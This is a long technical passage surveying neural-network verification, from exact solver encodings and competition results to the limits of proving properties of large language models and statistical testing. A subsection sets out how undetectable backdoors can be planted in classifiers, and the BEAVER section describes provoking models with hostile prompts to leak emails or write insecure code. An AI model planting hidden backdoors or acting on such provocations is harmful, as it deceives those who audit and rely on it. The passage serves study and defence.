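Instead of writing their own search, engineers can translate the network into a problem for general-purpose optimisation software. For each ReLU unit with input z between −2 and 2, they introduce its output a and a switch d that must be 0 or 1, with four conditions:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ 2d, a ≤ z + 2(1 − d).

The conditions force a = z when d = 1 and a = 0 when d = 0. The encoding is therefore exact, and a solver that maximises a₁ + a₂ finds the true maximum of 2.

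The solver usually begins by letting d take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the last two conditions gives 2a ≤ z + 2, or a ≤ z/2 + 1, which is the same line as before. So the solver starts from the bound of 3, then splits on the switches, much like branch and bound. Engineers can use mature software for this approach, but it gets slow on large networks. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses the approach only for smaller networks, and first computes tight ranges for the units with α-CROWN.

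NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers. It treats "on" and "off" as true and false. When a combination of settings rules out a counterexample, it records that combination to avoid exploring it again elsewhere in the search.

| Method | Upper bound on y | Sound | Complete | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 4 | Yes | No | Very cheap at almost any size |
| Linear bounds | 3 | Yes | No | Tighter, and still fast on GPUs |
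| Branch and bound | 2 | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks | Extra work only where the bounds are too loose |
| Exact encoding | 2 | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks | Mature, general-purpose solvers |

"Sound" here assumes that the program has no bugs and that its arithmetic is exact.

### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a fast method for every ReLU network would also give a fast method for a large family of problems that computer scientists have tried for decades to solve quickly, without success. One of these is 3-SAT, where the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C".

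The proof turns a 3-SAT problem into a ReLU network. One way to do this is to give the network one input per variable, set to 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "A or not B or C", a unit computes ReLU(b − a − c). It outputs 1 when b = 1 and a = c = 0, the only combination that breaks the clause, and 0 for the other seven combinations. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of all the clause units, so y₁ ≥ 1 only if every clause holds.

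An input could also be 0.5, which is neither true nor false, so the second output, y₂, adds up ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) over all the variables. This expression is 0 at a = 0 and a = 1 and positive in between. The 3-SAT problem has a solution exactly when some set of inputs between 0 and 1 gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A verifier that can always decide whether such inputs exist can therefore solve 3-SAT.

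NP-completeness describes the worst case. The networks that engineers train aren't designed to encode logic puzzles, and bounds may show that most of their units are stable. But if 3-SAT has no fast algorithm, as most computer scientists believe, no complete verifier can be fast on every network.

In the same paper, Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a verifier that extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. Reluplex lets a unit's input and output violate the ReLU relation temporarily, repairs the violations one by one, and splits a unit into cases only if repairs keep failing. They used it on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLU units each, and reported that these were about ten times as large as any that earlier methods had verified. The runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2025 verification competition, each of the 186 ACAS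 Xu problems had a time limit of 116 seconds.

### What current verifiers can prove

That competition, VNN-COMP, is the best public comparison of verifiers. In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks, after an eighth team withdrew. Sixteen benchmarks formed the regular track, and the nine that fewer teams had voted for formed an extended track. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and the teams had to commit to their settings before the final problems became public.

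A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong verdict cost 150. A tool that guesses when it is unsure therefore gains only if more than 94% of its guesses are right. Kaulen and colleagues report these results for the regular track:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled | Wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 2,575 | 0 |
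| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 2,437 | 5 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 2,092 | 0 |
| CORA | 926 | 946 | 1,872 | 2 |
| nnenum | 810 | 786 | 1,596 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 317 | 1,439 | 55 |
| NNV | 747 | 354 | 1,101 | 0 |

The totals differ partly because SobolBox entered nine of the regular benchmarks and α,β-CROWN entered all 16. The totals also don't measure what share of ordinary pictures a verifier can handle, because the benchmark designers chose the problems. For the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, for example, they removed pictures for which plain CROWN could already prove the property.

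The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but size is a poor guide to difficulty.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a drone controller) | 275 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT (small image transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| TLLVerifyBench (artificial test networks) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| cGAN (image generators) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
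| VGGNet16 (image classification) | 138 million | 150,528 |

VGGNet16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but some of its verification problems allow only a single pixel to change. Most units in the early layers don't depend on that pixel, and many later ones barely respond to it, so they stay on or off whatever the pixel's value, and the verifier has few units to split. If all 150,528 input values can change, the same network is far harder to verify. The largest TLLVerifyBench networks have only two inputs, and many of their parameters are zero. A claim that a tool "verified a network with 138 million parameters" therefore means little without information about how much of the input could vary.

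The next competition took place in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems in total. α,β-CROWN won again, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new tool, in two months with Claude Code, a coding agent based on a language model. Vibecheck combines linear bounds, zonotopes, exact encodings and a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs.

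SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, finished ninth. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if these fail, without ever splitting a problem into cases. It still finished ahead of four other tools, although some of them entered far fewer benchmarks. If SuperSimple solves nearly all of a benchmark, the organisers can tell that the benchmark has become too easy.

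The 2026 competition also introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the specification language. It has a formal grammar and can refer to several networks at once, which removes some of the limitations that Cordeiro and colleagues had criticised.

### Networks that steer a machine

Most VNN-COMP problems concern a single run of a network. A network used as a controller runs repeatedly, and each command changes the state of the machine that the network receives next. To verify this closed loop, a tool starts with a box containing every possible starting state. It bounds the network's commands for that box, then uses the machine's equations of motion to enclose every state the machine could reach before the next command. The tool repeats these steps until the end of the period being checked. If no enclosure touches an unsafe state, the machine is safe for that period.

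The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 such systems. In one, a network controls a car that is 79 to 100 metres behind another when the car in front brakes. The network has five layers of 20 units and gives a new command every 0.1 seconds. The property is that for five seconds, the gap never falls below 10 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved this in less than four seconds. The proof does not cover what happens after those five seconds, or a lead car that brakes harder.

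Longer runs are much harder to verify because each enclosure is always slightly too large and is the starting point for the next. If every step inflated the enclosure by 1%, it would be 1.6 times too wide after 50 steps and about 145 times after 500. One benchmark, a pole balanced on a cart, runs for 500 steps, with a command every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds. Only CORA proved its property, and only after shrinking each side of the starting box to 40% of its original length. The box has four dimensions, so the proof covers 2.6% of its original volume.

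None of the tools solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, even though simulations suggest that its controller is safe. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the property to be proved, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach could prove it after halving the range of starting velocities. The tools also have different strengths. CORA verified a drone controller in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour and JuliaReach couldn't verify it. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach found proofs for one double-pendulum controller, but CORA did not.

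The result also depends on how engineers describe the network's surroundings, because changing the description changes the system being verified. In a collision avoidance benchmark, an aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, and the pilot can follow each advisory with different accelerations. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft stays clear if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst one. For a single pendulum, three tools proved the property, while a fourth, immrax, found a violation because it modeled the network as updating its command continuously rather than every 0.05 seconds.

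The controllers in the competition have at most 1,000 units and 12 inputs. Closed-loop verification therefore handles much smaller networks than the verification of single runs does.

### Training a network to be easier to verify

Engineers can also train the network to be easier to verify, instead of improving the verifier. Standard training lowers the error on each example, whereas certified training draws a box around each example, bounds the network's outputs over the whole box, and lowers the worst error that these bounds allow. Interval bounds are a common choice because they are quick to compute, and training has to compute bounds millions of times. Certified training favours parameters for which the bounds are tight, for example because fewer units can switch between on and off inside a box.

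In one of the ARCH benchmarks, a robot has to drive around an obstacle and reach a goal. The designers trained one controller in the standard way, on single states, and another with the same layout on sets of states. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting states into 640 boxes for the standard controller, but only 25 for the other. JuliaReach could verify only the controller trained on sets.

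The loss of accuracy is considerable for image classifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University produced with recent certified training methods and then checked with α,β-CROWN on 10,000 pictures each. In the table, "Change" is the number of steps, on a scale from 0 to 255, by which every colour value can shift.

| Data set and change | Network | Correct | Proved robust | No verdict after 1,000 seconds |
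|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Networks trained only for accuracy have scored above 95% on CIFAR-10 for years. A network that can be proved robust to pixel shifts of up to two steps on two thirds of the pictures makes at least three times as many errors on unaltered pictures. When the proof has to cover shifts of up to eight steps, the network gets more than four in ten unaltered pictures wrong, an error rate few people would accept at a level crossing.

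The timeouts also make the networks hard to compare. At two steps, α,β-CROWN proved 60.28% of pictures robust for the wide network and 66.04% for the narrower one. If all the pictures without a verdict were also robust, those figures would rise to 74.61% and 72.62%, so the results don't show which network is more robust. Across the six networks Kaulen tested, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs ended without a verdict. At 1,000 seconds each, these runs took about 35 days of computing.

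### When the verifier is wrong

A bug can make a verifier unsound, and the false proofs it then produces look the same as valid ones. These bugs are hard to find because nobody knows the right answers to most benchmark problems in advance.

Counterexamples are easier to check than proofs. If two tools in VNN-COMP disagree, the organisers run the network on the proposed counterexample, and if it breaks the property, the tool that reported a proof was wrong. In 2026, a last-minute bug caused a new tool, Agate, to submit invalid counterexamples. The organisers' check rejected them, and Agate came last. But if every tool wrongly reports a proof, this check won't reveal the error, so the zero for α,β-CROWN in the 2025 results only means that nobody produced a valid counterexample to one of its proofs.

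SobolBox accounts for most of the wrong verdicts in 2025. It runs the network on many well-spread inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". Because rounding differs between machines, the organisers also did a second count that accepted counterexamples missing the limit by up to a millionth. In that count, SobolBox had 437 wrong verdicts, CORA 20, NNV 19, NeuralSAT 17 and PyRAT 2. This suggests that many of the doubtful proofs concern properties that are only barely true or false.

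Benchmarks with known answers can reveal errors even when all the tools agree. SAT ReLU consists of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, in the way described above. Half of these problems have a solution and half don't, so the correct verdict is known for every network. SoundnessBench instead builds in counterexamples that the usual search methods are unlikely to find. In the 2025 version, every property was false, so any reported proof pointed to a bug.

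Developers can also test a verifier's intermediate results. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every value lies within the bounds it has computed. In the two-unit example, the output at (1, 0) is 2, so an upper bound of 1.8 would reveal a mistake. This method finds only errors that the samples expose.

A more thorough solution is for the verifier to write down its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. For the two-unit network, the proof would list the three cases and the calculation for each, such as "both units on: y = 2x₁, and x₁ ≤ 1, so y ≤ 2". The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right. It doesn't matter how the verifier chose its splits, or whether a person or a language model wrote its code. Proofs can contain a huge number of cases, which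 take time to store and check. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring such proofs from every tool as a longer-term goal for the competition.

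## Why proofs do not reach large models, and what has been proved instead

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters, whereas Llama 3.3, a language model that anyone can download, has 70 billion. The gap comes from several separate problems, not just size, and solving one would leave the others in place. Some researchers have therefore proved narrower statements that don't cover all inputs, and a few of these apply to models with tens of billions of parameters.

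### Cases and bounds

Branch and bound may have to check 2ⁿ cases for n units that can be on or off. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, while a language model with 80 layers of 28,000 units each would compute 2.24 million per token. Most language models also use smooth functions instead of ReLU. Splitting a smooth unit's range never makes the unit exactly linear, so the verifier never reaches final cases that a linear solver can settle. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) notes that verification is at least as hard with smooth functions as with ReLU, and that exactly how hard is not yet known.

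Bounds also get looser with every layer. For example, a layer might compute (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Applying it twice gives back x₁ and x₂, so after 80 such layers, inputs between −1 and 1 are unchanged. But interval bounds double every two layers because they don't account for how the two numbers depend on each other. After 80 layers, they run from about −1.1 trillion to 1.1 trillion. Linear bounds would be exact here because the layers are linear. In a real network, every nonlinear unit adds a small error, which later layers can amplify in the same way.

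Engineers could limit this growth by training each layer to amplify differences by at most a fixed factor. A factor of 1.1 still allows a 2,000-fold increase over 80 layers. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, argue that strict limits suit language models poorly. The limits prevent a model from concentrating on one relevant word among many, and in experiments they have reduced accuracy while providing only very small guarantees.

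### Spreading the work over more GPUs

Verifiers often run out of memory before they run out of time. α-CROWN stores an adjustable slope for the units in every open case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured its memory use on a handwritten-digit recognition network with 1.5 megabytes of parameters. With 4,096 cases in progress at once, the verifier needed about 1,540 megabytes, of which the parameters made up less than 0.1%.

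Developers of large models divide them among many GPUs during training, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two of their techniques to verification, using two GPUs. In one, tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of every layer and does part of the calculation. This cut the memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes on a network with just over a billion parameters, but that network had only one hidden layer, so it hardly tested whether the technique works on deep networks. Keeping linear bounds throughout a deeper network would require the GPUs to exchange data constantly, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds for some of the inner units. The final bounds differed from the single-GPU ones by up to 5.6 on one digit-recognition network and by up to 792 on a deeper one. They were still sound, but an error of 792 in a classifier's scores makes them too loose to prove much.

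In the other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU stores half of the parameters and fetches the other half of a layer just before using it. When the problem was not split into cases, the bounds were identical to those from one GPU, and peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide networks. With branch and bound, the saving disappeared because the technique divides the parameters but not the slopes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that dividing the slopes is the next step. Their results do not show how any of this works on more than two GPUs.

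### Attention

Language models are transformers, a kind of network in which each token collects information from the tokens before it. This step, called attention, causes difficulties that simple ReLU networks don't have. The layer first computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The result for token n is

h = Σᵢ vᵢ exp(q·kᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ),

where q is the query of token n, both sums run over the tokens up to n, and q·kᵢ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Softmax is the step that turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The result is an average of the values, in which tokens with high scores count most.

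A simple network multiplies its inputs only by fixed parameters, but here q and k both change with the input, and a verifier has to enclose their product between flat planes. If q and k each lie between −1 and 1, the tightest upper planes are q − k + 1 and k − q + 1, and the tightest lower planes are q + k − 1 and −q − k − 1. At q = k = 0, these planes allow any value from −1 to 1, although the product is 0. Doubling both ranges makes this error four times as large.

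Softmax adds to the problem. Suppose there are two tokens, both with a value of 10 and a score between −1 and 1. The result is 10 whatever the scores are, because the weights add up to 1. But each weight can be anywhere between 0.12 and 0.88, and a verifier that tracks the two ranges separately can only conclude that the result lies between 2.4 and 17.6. Better methods account for the weights adding up to 1, but need more computation. Any remaining error in one token then spreads to all later tokens in the next layer.

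The transformer benchmark in the 2025 competition shows the scale verifiers have reached. Kaulen and colleagues describe two networks that cut a 32-by-32-pixel picture into 4 or 16 pieces, which serve as tokens. One has two layers and the other three, and both have fewer than 80,000 parameters. The designers deliberately kept them this small and replaced layer normalization, a standard step that divides a token's numbers by their own spread, with a version that divides by fixed numbers. The two networks classify 59.78% and 62.21% of ordinary pictures correctly.

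Each problem lets every colour value change by one step on the 0 to 255 scale and has a time limit of 100 seconds. As in the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the designers left out pictures that a quick method could already prove robust, and here they also left out those with a known counterexample. Another benchmark includes an image-generating transformer with only five inputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the networks in the 2026 transformer benchmark were still in the same size range. Llama 3.3 has about 900,000 times as many parameters.

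Vorobyov and Ilyushin also ran the two-layer network on their two GPUs, after repairing three operations that failed when the verifier handled several cases at once. The network's parameters take up 0.3 megabytes, but processing 78 cases used 1,020 megabytes of memory on each GPU.

### The number of possible prompts

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible prompts of 20 tokens. A computer that checked a trillion per second would need 10⁸⁸ seconds to check them all. A proof can cover every point in a box without checking each one, so the number of prompts alone doesn't rule out verification. But prompts don't form a box, and the chatbot experiments showed that boxes match sets of sentences poorly.

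Agarwal and colleagues state that, in the worst case, a verifier that can only send prompts to the model and read the answers needs a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs. To see why, suppose it declares a property proved after trying every prompt except one. A second model could give the same answers to all those prompts and break the property on the last one. The verifier would declare the property proved for that model too, so it isn't sound. Picking prompts at random doesn't help, because if only one prompt breaks the property, a billion random prompts would include it with a probability of only 10⁻⁹¹.

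This argument doesn't apply to a verifier that can read the parameters, or to one that covers a smaller set of prompts whose structure it can exploit. Most of the methods below use one of these approaches, and others give only a statistical answer.

### Decidable, but out of reach

Some people argue that nobody can ever verify AI systems because the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve it correctly in every case. They usually cite Rice's theorem. Rice proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none.

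This argument is wrong for a model with fixed parameters and a limit on the length of its prompts and answers. Such a model has finitely many possible prompts and answers, and the computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. A program could go through every prompt, compute the probability of every answer, and check any property that a program can check on a single answer. It would always finish, so the question is decidable, but with 10¹⁰⁰ prompts it would take far too long to be useful.

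Some questions about infinitely many inputs are decidable too. Bollig states properties of ReLU networks in linear real arithmetic, a language of sums, comparisons and phrases such as "for all x", and proves that a program can decide whether any statement in it is true. To do this, Bollig represents real numbers as infinite strings of digits and builds a simple machine that reads them. Bollig's notes also contain an undecidability proof for recurrent networks, which read a sequence of any length and update a list of numbers at each step. That proof relies on exact numbers, which can hold unlimited information. If each number has 16 bits, the network has finitely many possible states and the question becomes decidable.

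Rice's theorem does apply to an agent with unlimited memory, such as a language model that can write to a file of any size and keep working forever. If the agent follows instructions reliably, it can carry out any computer program step by step. Someone could tell it to run a program P and then delete the customer database. A method that always correctly predicts whether an agent deletes the database could therefore predict whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

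Real agents have finite memory, and operators can limit the number of steps. Whether an agent deletes the database within 1,000 steps is therefore decidable, though there are again usually too many cases to check them all. Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, and engineers regularly prove properties of particular programs, especially ones they wrote with a proof in mind.

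### Defects that someone hides on purpose

Reading the parameters may not be enough if the supplier of a model is dishonest. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved that a supplier can give a classifier a backdoor, a secret way to change its answers, and that no efficient test can detect it. One construction uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier adds a component that checks whether tiny details of the input form a valid signature and, if so, changes the answer. A customer who only tries inputs would almost never find a valid signature. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that secure signatures exist.

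An engineer who inspects the parameters might notice the extra component, so Goldwasser and her co-authors give another construction that hides the backdoor in the random numbers used in training. Even someone who has all the parameters and the training data can't detect it efficiently, though an exhaustive search could still find it. This result needs a stronger assumption, that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve, and it covers only some simple kinds of training.

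A classifier with such a backdoor isn't locally robust, because a small change to the input flips its answer, so a sound verifier will never prove it robust. An efficient, sound verifier must also fail on nearly all honest classifiers of the same kind, because otherwise its verdicts would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. This is not evidence that anyone has hidden such a backdoor in a language model, and the theorem does not cover defects that arise by accident.

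### BEAVER: bounding the answers to one prompt

One way to prove something about a large model is to consider one prompt at a time. Because a language model outputs next-token probabilities, a single run gives exact information about many possible answers. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to calculate lower and upper limits on the probability that the answer to a given prompt passes a check. The check can be any program that takes the whole answer as input and always returns the same result for the same text.

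Suppose an answer passes if it doesn't reveal an email address, and the first run gives these probabilities for the first token: 0.7 for "Sorry", 0.2 for an address and 0.1 for everything else. (A real address would take several tokens.) The probability of passing could still be anything from 0 to 1. BEAVER always continues with the most likely unfinished text, so it runs the model on "Sorry". If the model stops there with probability 0.9, the complete answer "Sorry" has probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. This answer passes, so the lower limit rises to 0.63. BEAVER next runs the model on the address. If the model stops there with probability 0.75, that answer has probability 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. It fails, so the upper limit drops to 0.85. After three runs, the probability of passing lies between 0.63 and 0.85. The remaining 0.22 is the total probability of the answers BEAVER hasn't examined.

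The limits are correct whenever the user stops. The user can also set a tolerance ε, in which case BEAVER continues until no unexamined text has a probability above ε. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration reaches this point in fewer runs. The probabilities of all possible beginnings of the same length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε of them can exceed ε. For answers of up to 32 tokens and ε = 0.001, BEAVER therefore needs fewer than 32,000 runs, though the experiments allowed only 2,500 runs.

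Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters would reveal email addresses from the files of the energy company Enron, complete C or C++ code insecurely, or continue a text in a toxic way. For each of these three tasks, they combined 32 to 50 requests with instructions meant to provoke bad answers and drew 300 prompts from the combinations. They called a prompt risky if they could prove that more than 10% of the model's answers fail that task's check, safe if they could prove that at most 10% do, and undecided if they could prove neither.

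| Model | Code: risky | Code: safe | Code: open | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes on one H100, a data-centre GPU, or on two for Llama. Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with drawing random answers and adding up the probabilities of the different ones, which also gives correct limits. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky and needed less than a quarter of the runs. On code, it proved only 1.2 times as many. A 2026 method by Nazeri and co-authors gives only a lower limit on the probability of bad answers, so it can prove that a prompt is risky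 but never that it is safe.

These proofs are about real language models of a useful size, but each one applies to only a single prompt and gives no guarantee for the same request in different words. Wadhwa and colleagues use ordinary statistics to extend the results to the whole collection of hostile prompts. They conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of its email prompts are risky for every model.

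The word "safe" is also lenient, since up to one answer in ten may still fail. The hospital in the earlier example could accept only one harmful misreading in 10,000 orders, even with a pharmacist checking. To certify that limit, BEAVER would have to examine nearly all of the probability. In the experiments, it left the least likely tokens at each step unexamined, up to 1% of the probability. That gap is small enough for a 10% limit but far too large for a limit of one in 10,000.

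Answer length is a harder obstacle. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, the most likely 32-token answer has a probability of 3.4%, and the most likely 500-token answer about 10⁻²³. Almost all of the probability then belongs to answers that are each far too rare to examine, so the lower and upper bounds stay close to 0 and 1.

The proof also depends on the check. For toxicity, the check was Detoxify, a learned classifier, so "safe" means that another model would rarely flag the output as toxic. Wadhwa and colleagues correctly reply that ordinary benchmarks use the same checks, but readers expect more from a proof than from a benchmark score.

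BEAVER's most practical result may be about reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers often judge such a model by reading the chain. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled chains from two models and examined those whose draft code passed the security check. For 22% of these chains in one model and 49% in the other, they proved that the final answer fails the check more than 10% of the time.

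### Translating transformers into automata

Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. The automaton has a fixed number of states, and each token moves it from one state to another with a certain weight. To find the weight of a text, one multiplies the weights along each path through the states and adds the results. Computer scientists have standard methods for comparing and combining automata, so with an accurate translation of the transformer, they could calculate the total probability of all texts that contain a forbidden phrase.

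The first step rewrites attention as a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running average of the values. If the first two tokens both have score 0 and their values are 2 and 4, the average should be 3, but the published formula divides by the sum of the exponentiated scores twice and gives 1.5. Leaving out the second division fixes the mistake. A more serious problem is that the network needs the last token's query before it reads the first token. In a one-layer model, one could run a copy of the network for each possible last token, because the query depends only on that token, but in a deeper model the query depends on the whole text.

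The second step turns the recurrent network into an automaton. It fills in a table with a row for every beginning of a text and a column for every ending, where each cell holds the model's output for the two joined together. If an automaton with d states can produce these outputs, the table's rank (the largest number of rows of which none is a linear combination of the others) is at most d, and a standard matrix calculation recovers the automaton. Otherwise the result is approximate, and Agarwal and colleagues bound its error in terms of the error in the table.

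With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the table has about 10 billion entries if the beginning and the ending are each at most one token long, and about 10²⁰ if each is at most two. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't run the method on a real transformer, so no model has been verified this way. Their proofs are only sketches and cover a single attention layer.

They also describe a test of whether a model's output distribution lies within a distance ε of a known automaton's, using only samples of the model's text. As stated, the test accepts distances just below ε and rejects those just above it. No finite number of samples is enough to do that reliably, so the test would need a gap between the two thresholds. The number of samples needed also grows almost in proportion to the number of possible texts.

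### Proofs from an understanding of the model

Checking every input proves how accurate a model is, but it is the longest possible proof. Someone who understands how the model works may find a shorter one. Jason Gross and co-authors tried this in 2024 on one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all, so the researchers knew the true accuracy and could compare it with what their shorter proofs established.

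Such a transformer can solve the task by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying the one that gets the most. If an engineer can show that each number gets much more attention than any smaller one, the proof can work mainly with pairs of numbers, of which there are only 4,096. The result is a guaranteed lower limit on accuracy over all inputs, which is stronger than an average over test examples.

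Gross and co-authors found that shorter proofs gave weaker limits, and that understanding the model better gave stronger limits for proofs of the same length. The parameters also contain small, unexplained irregularities. A proof has to assume that their effects all add up in the worst way, and this worst-case error soon dominates the result. Large models have many more such irregularities, and nobody understands their calculations nearly as well as those of a one-layer model that picks the largest of four numbers.

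### Randomized smoothing, and why it suits text badly

Randomized smoothing works on networks of almost any size, but its guarantee is probabilistic. It treats the network as a black box. The engineer adds random noise to many copies of a picture, has the network classify each one, and takes the most common answer. The guarantee applies to that answer, not to the network's classification of a single picture.

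Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, which follows a normal distribution, let p₁ be the probability of the most common class among noisy copies, and let p₂ be that of the runner-up. The result of the vote stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. A standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the formula gives R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 1.16.

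The formula describes the worst case, in which all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary. Normal noise exceeds 2.33 standard deviations in a given direction only 1% of the time. If 1% of the noisy copies cross the boundary and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the boundary must be 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16 from the original picture. Moving the picture that far toward the boundary puts it on the boundary, where the vote is tied.

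When colour values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 allows one value to change completely. If the change is spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel picture, each value can change by only about three quarters of a step on a 0 to 255 scale.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this formula in 2019 and applied it to full-size photographs with a network of about 25 million parameters, using 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. Because p₁ is estimated from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, one can be 99.9% confident only that p₁ is at least 0.99993, so R can't exceed about 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Some of the competition tools now use statistical methods too. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV has one for larger networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

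Researchers delete or replace tokens in text because it has no equivalent of slightly noisy pixels. Suppose a system classifies a 20-token message by a vote over random selections of five tokens. If an attacker replaces one token, 25% of the selections contain it, so the replacement cannot change the result if the correct class originally had more than 75% of the votes. If the attacker replaces two tokens, 45% of the selections contain at least one of them, and the correct class needs about 95% of the original votes. With three replaced tokens, the share is 60%, so even a unanimous original vote would not guarantee the result.

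The classifier also has to work from five tokens out of 20, which may be enough to recognise the topic of a message but not to read a medication order. Keeping more tokens makes the classifier more accurate but weakens the guarantee. If 15 of the 20 are kept, a single replaced token affects 75% of the selections and could overturn a unanimous vote. Voting also requires a short list of possible answers, because two free-form answers of 100 words will rarely be identical.

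## Testing: how much a number of trials can show

When no proof covers how a system will actually be used, engineers run it many times and count its failures. They can do this with a model of any size because they need only inputs, outputs and a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the number of trials they need grows as the acceptable failure probability shrinks.

### The 3/p rule

Suppose a system fails with probability p on every trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want a run so long that a system this bad would have at most a 5% chance of surviving it:

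(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is −3.00 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7/p trials in total, rather than 3/p, to make the same claim.

| System | Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time needed |
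|---|---|---|---|
| Flight computer | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years on one machine |
| Driverless car | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour |
| Dose-reading model | 1 per million orders | 3 million orders | 1,500 days at 2,000 orders a day |

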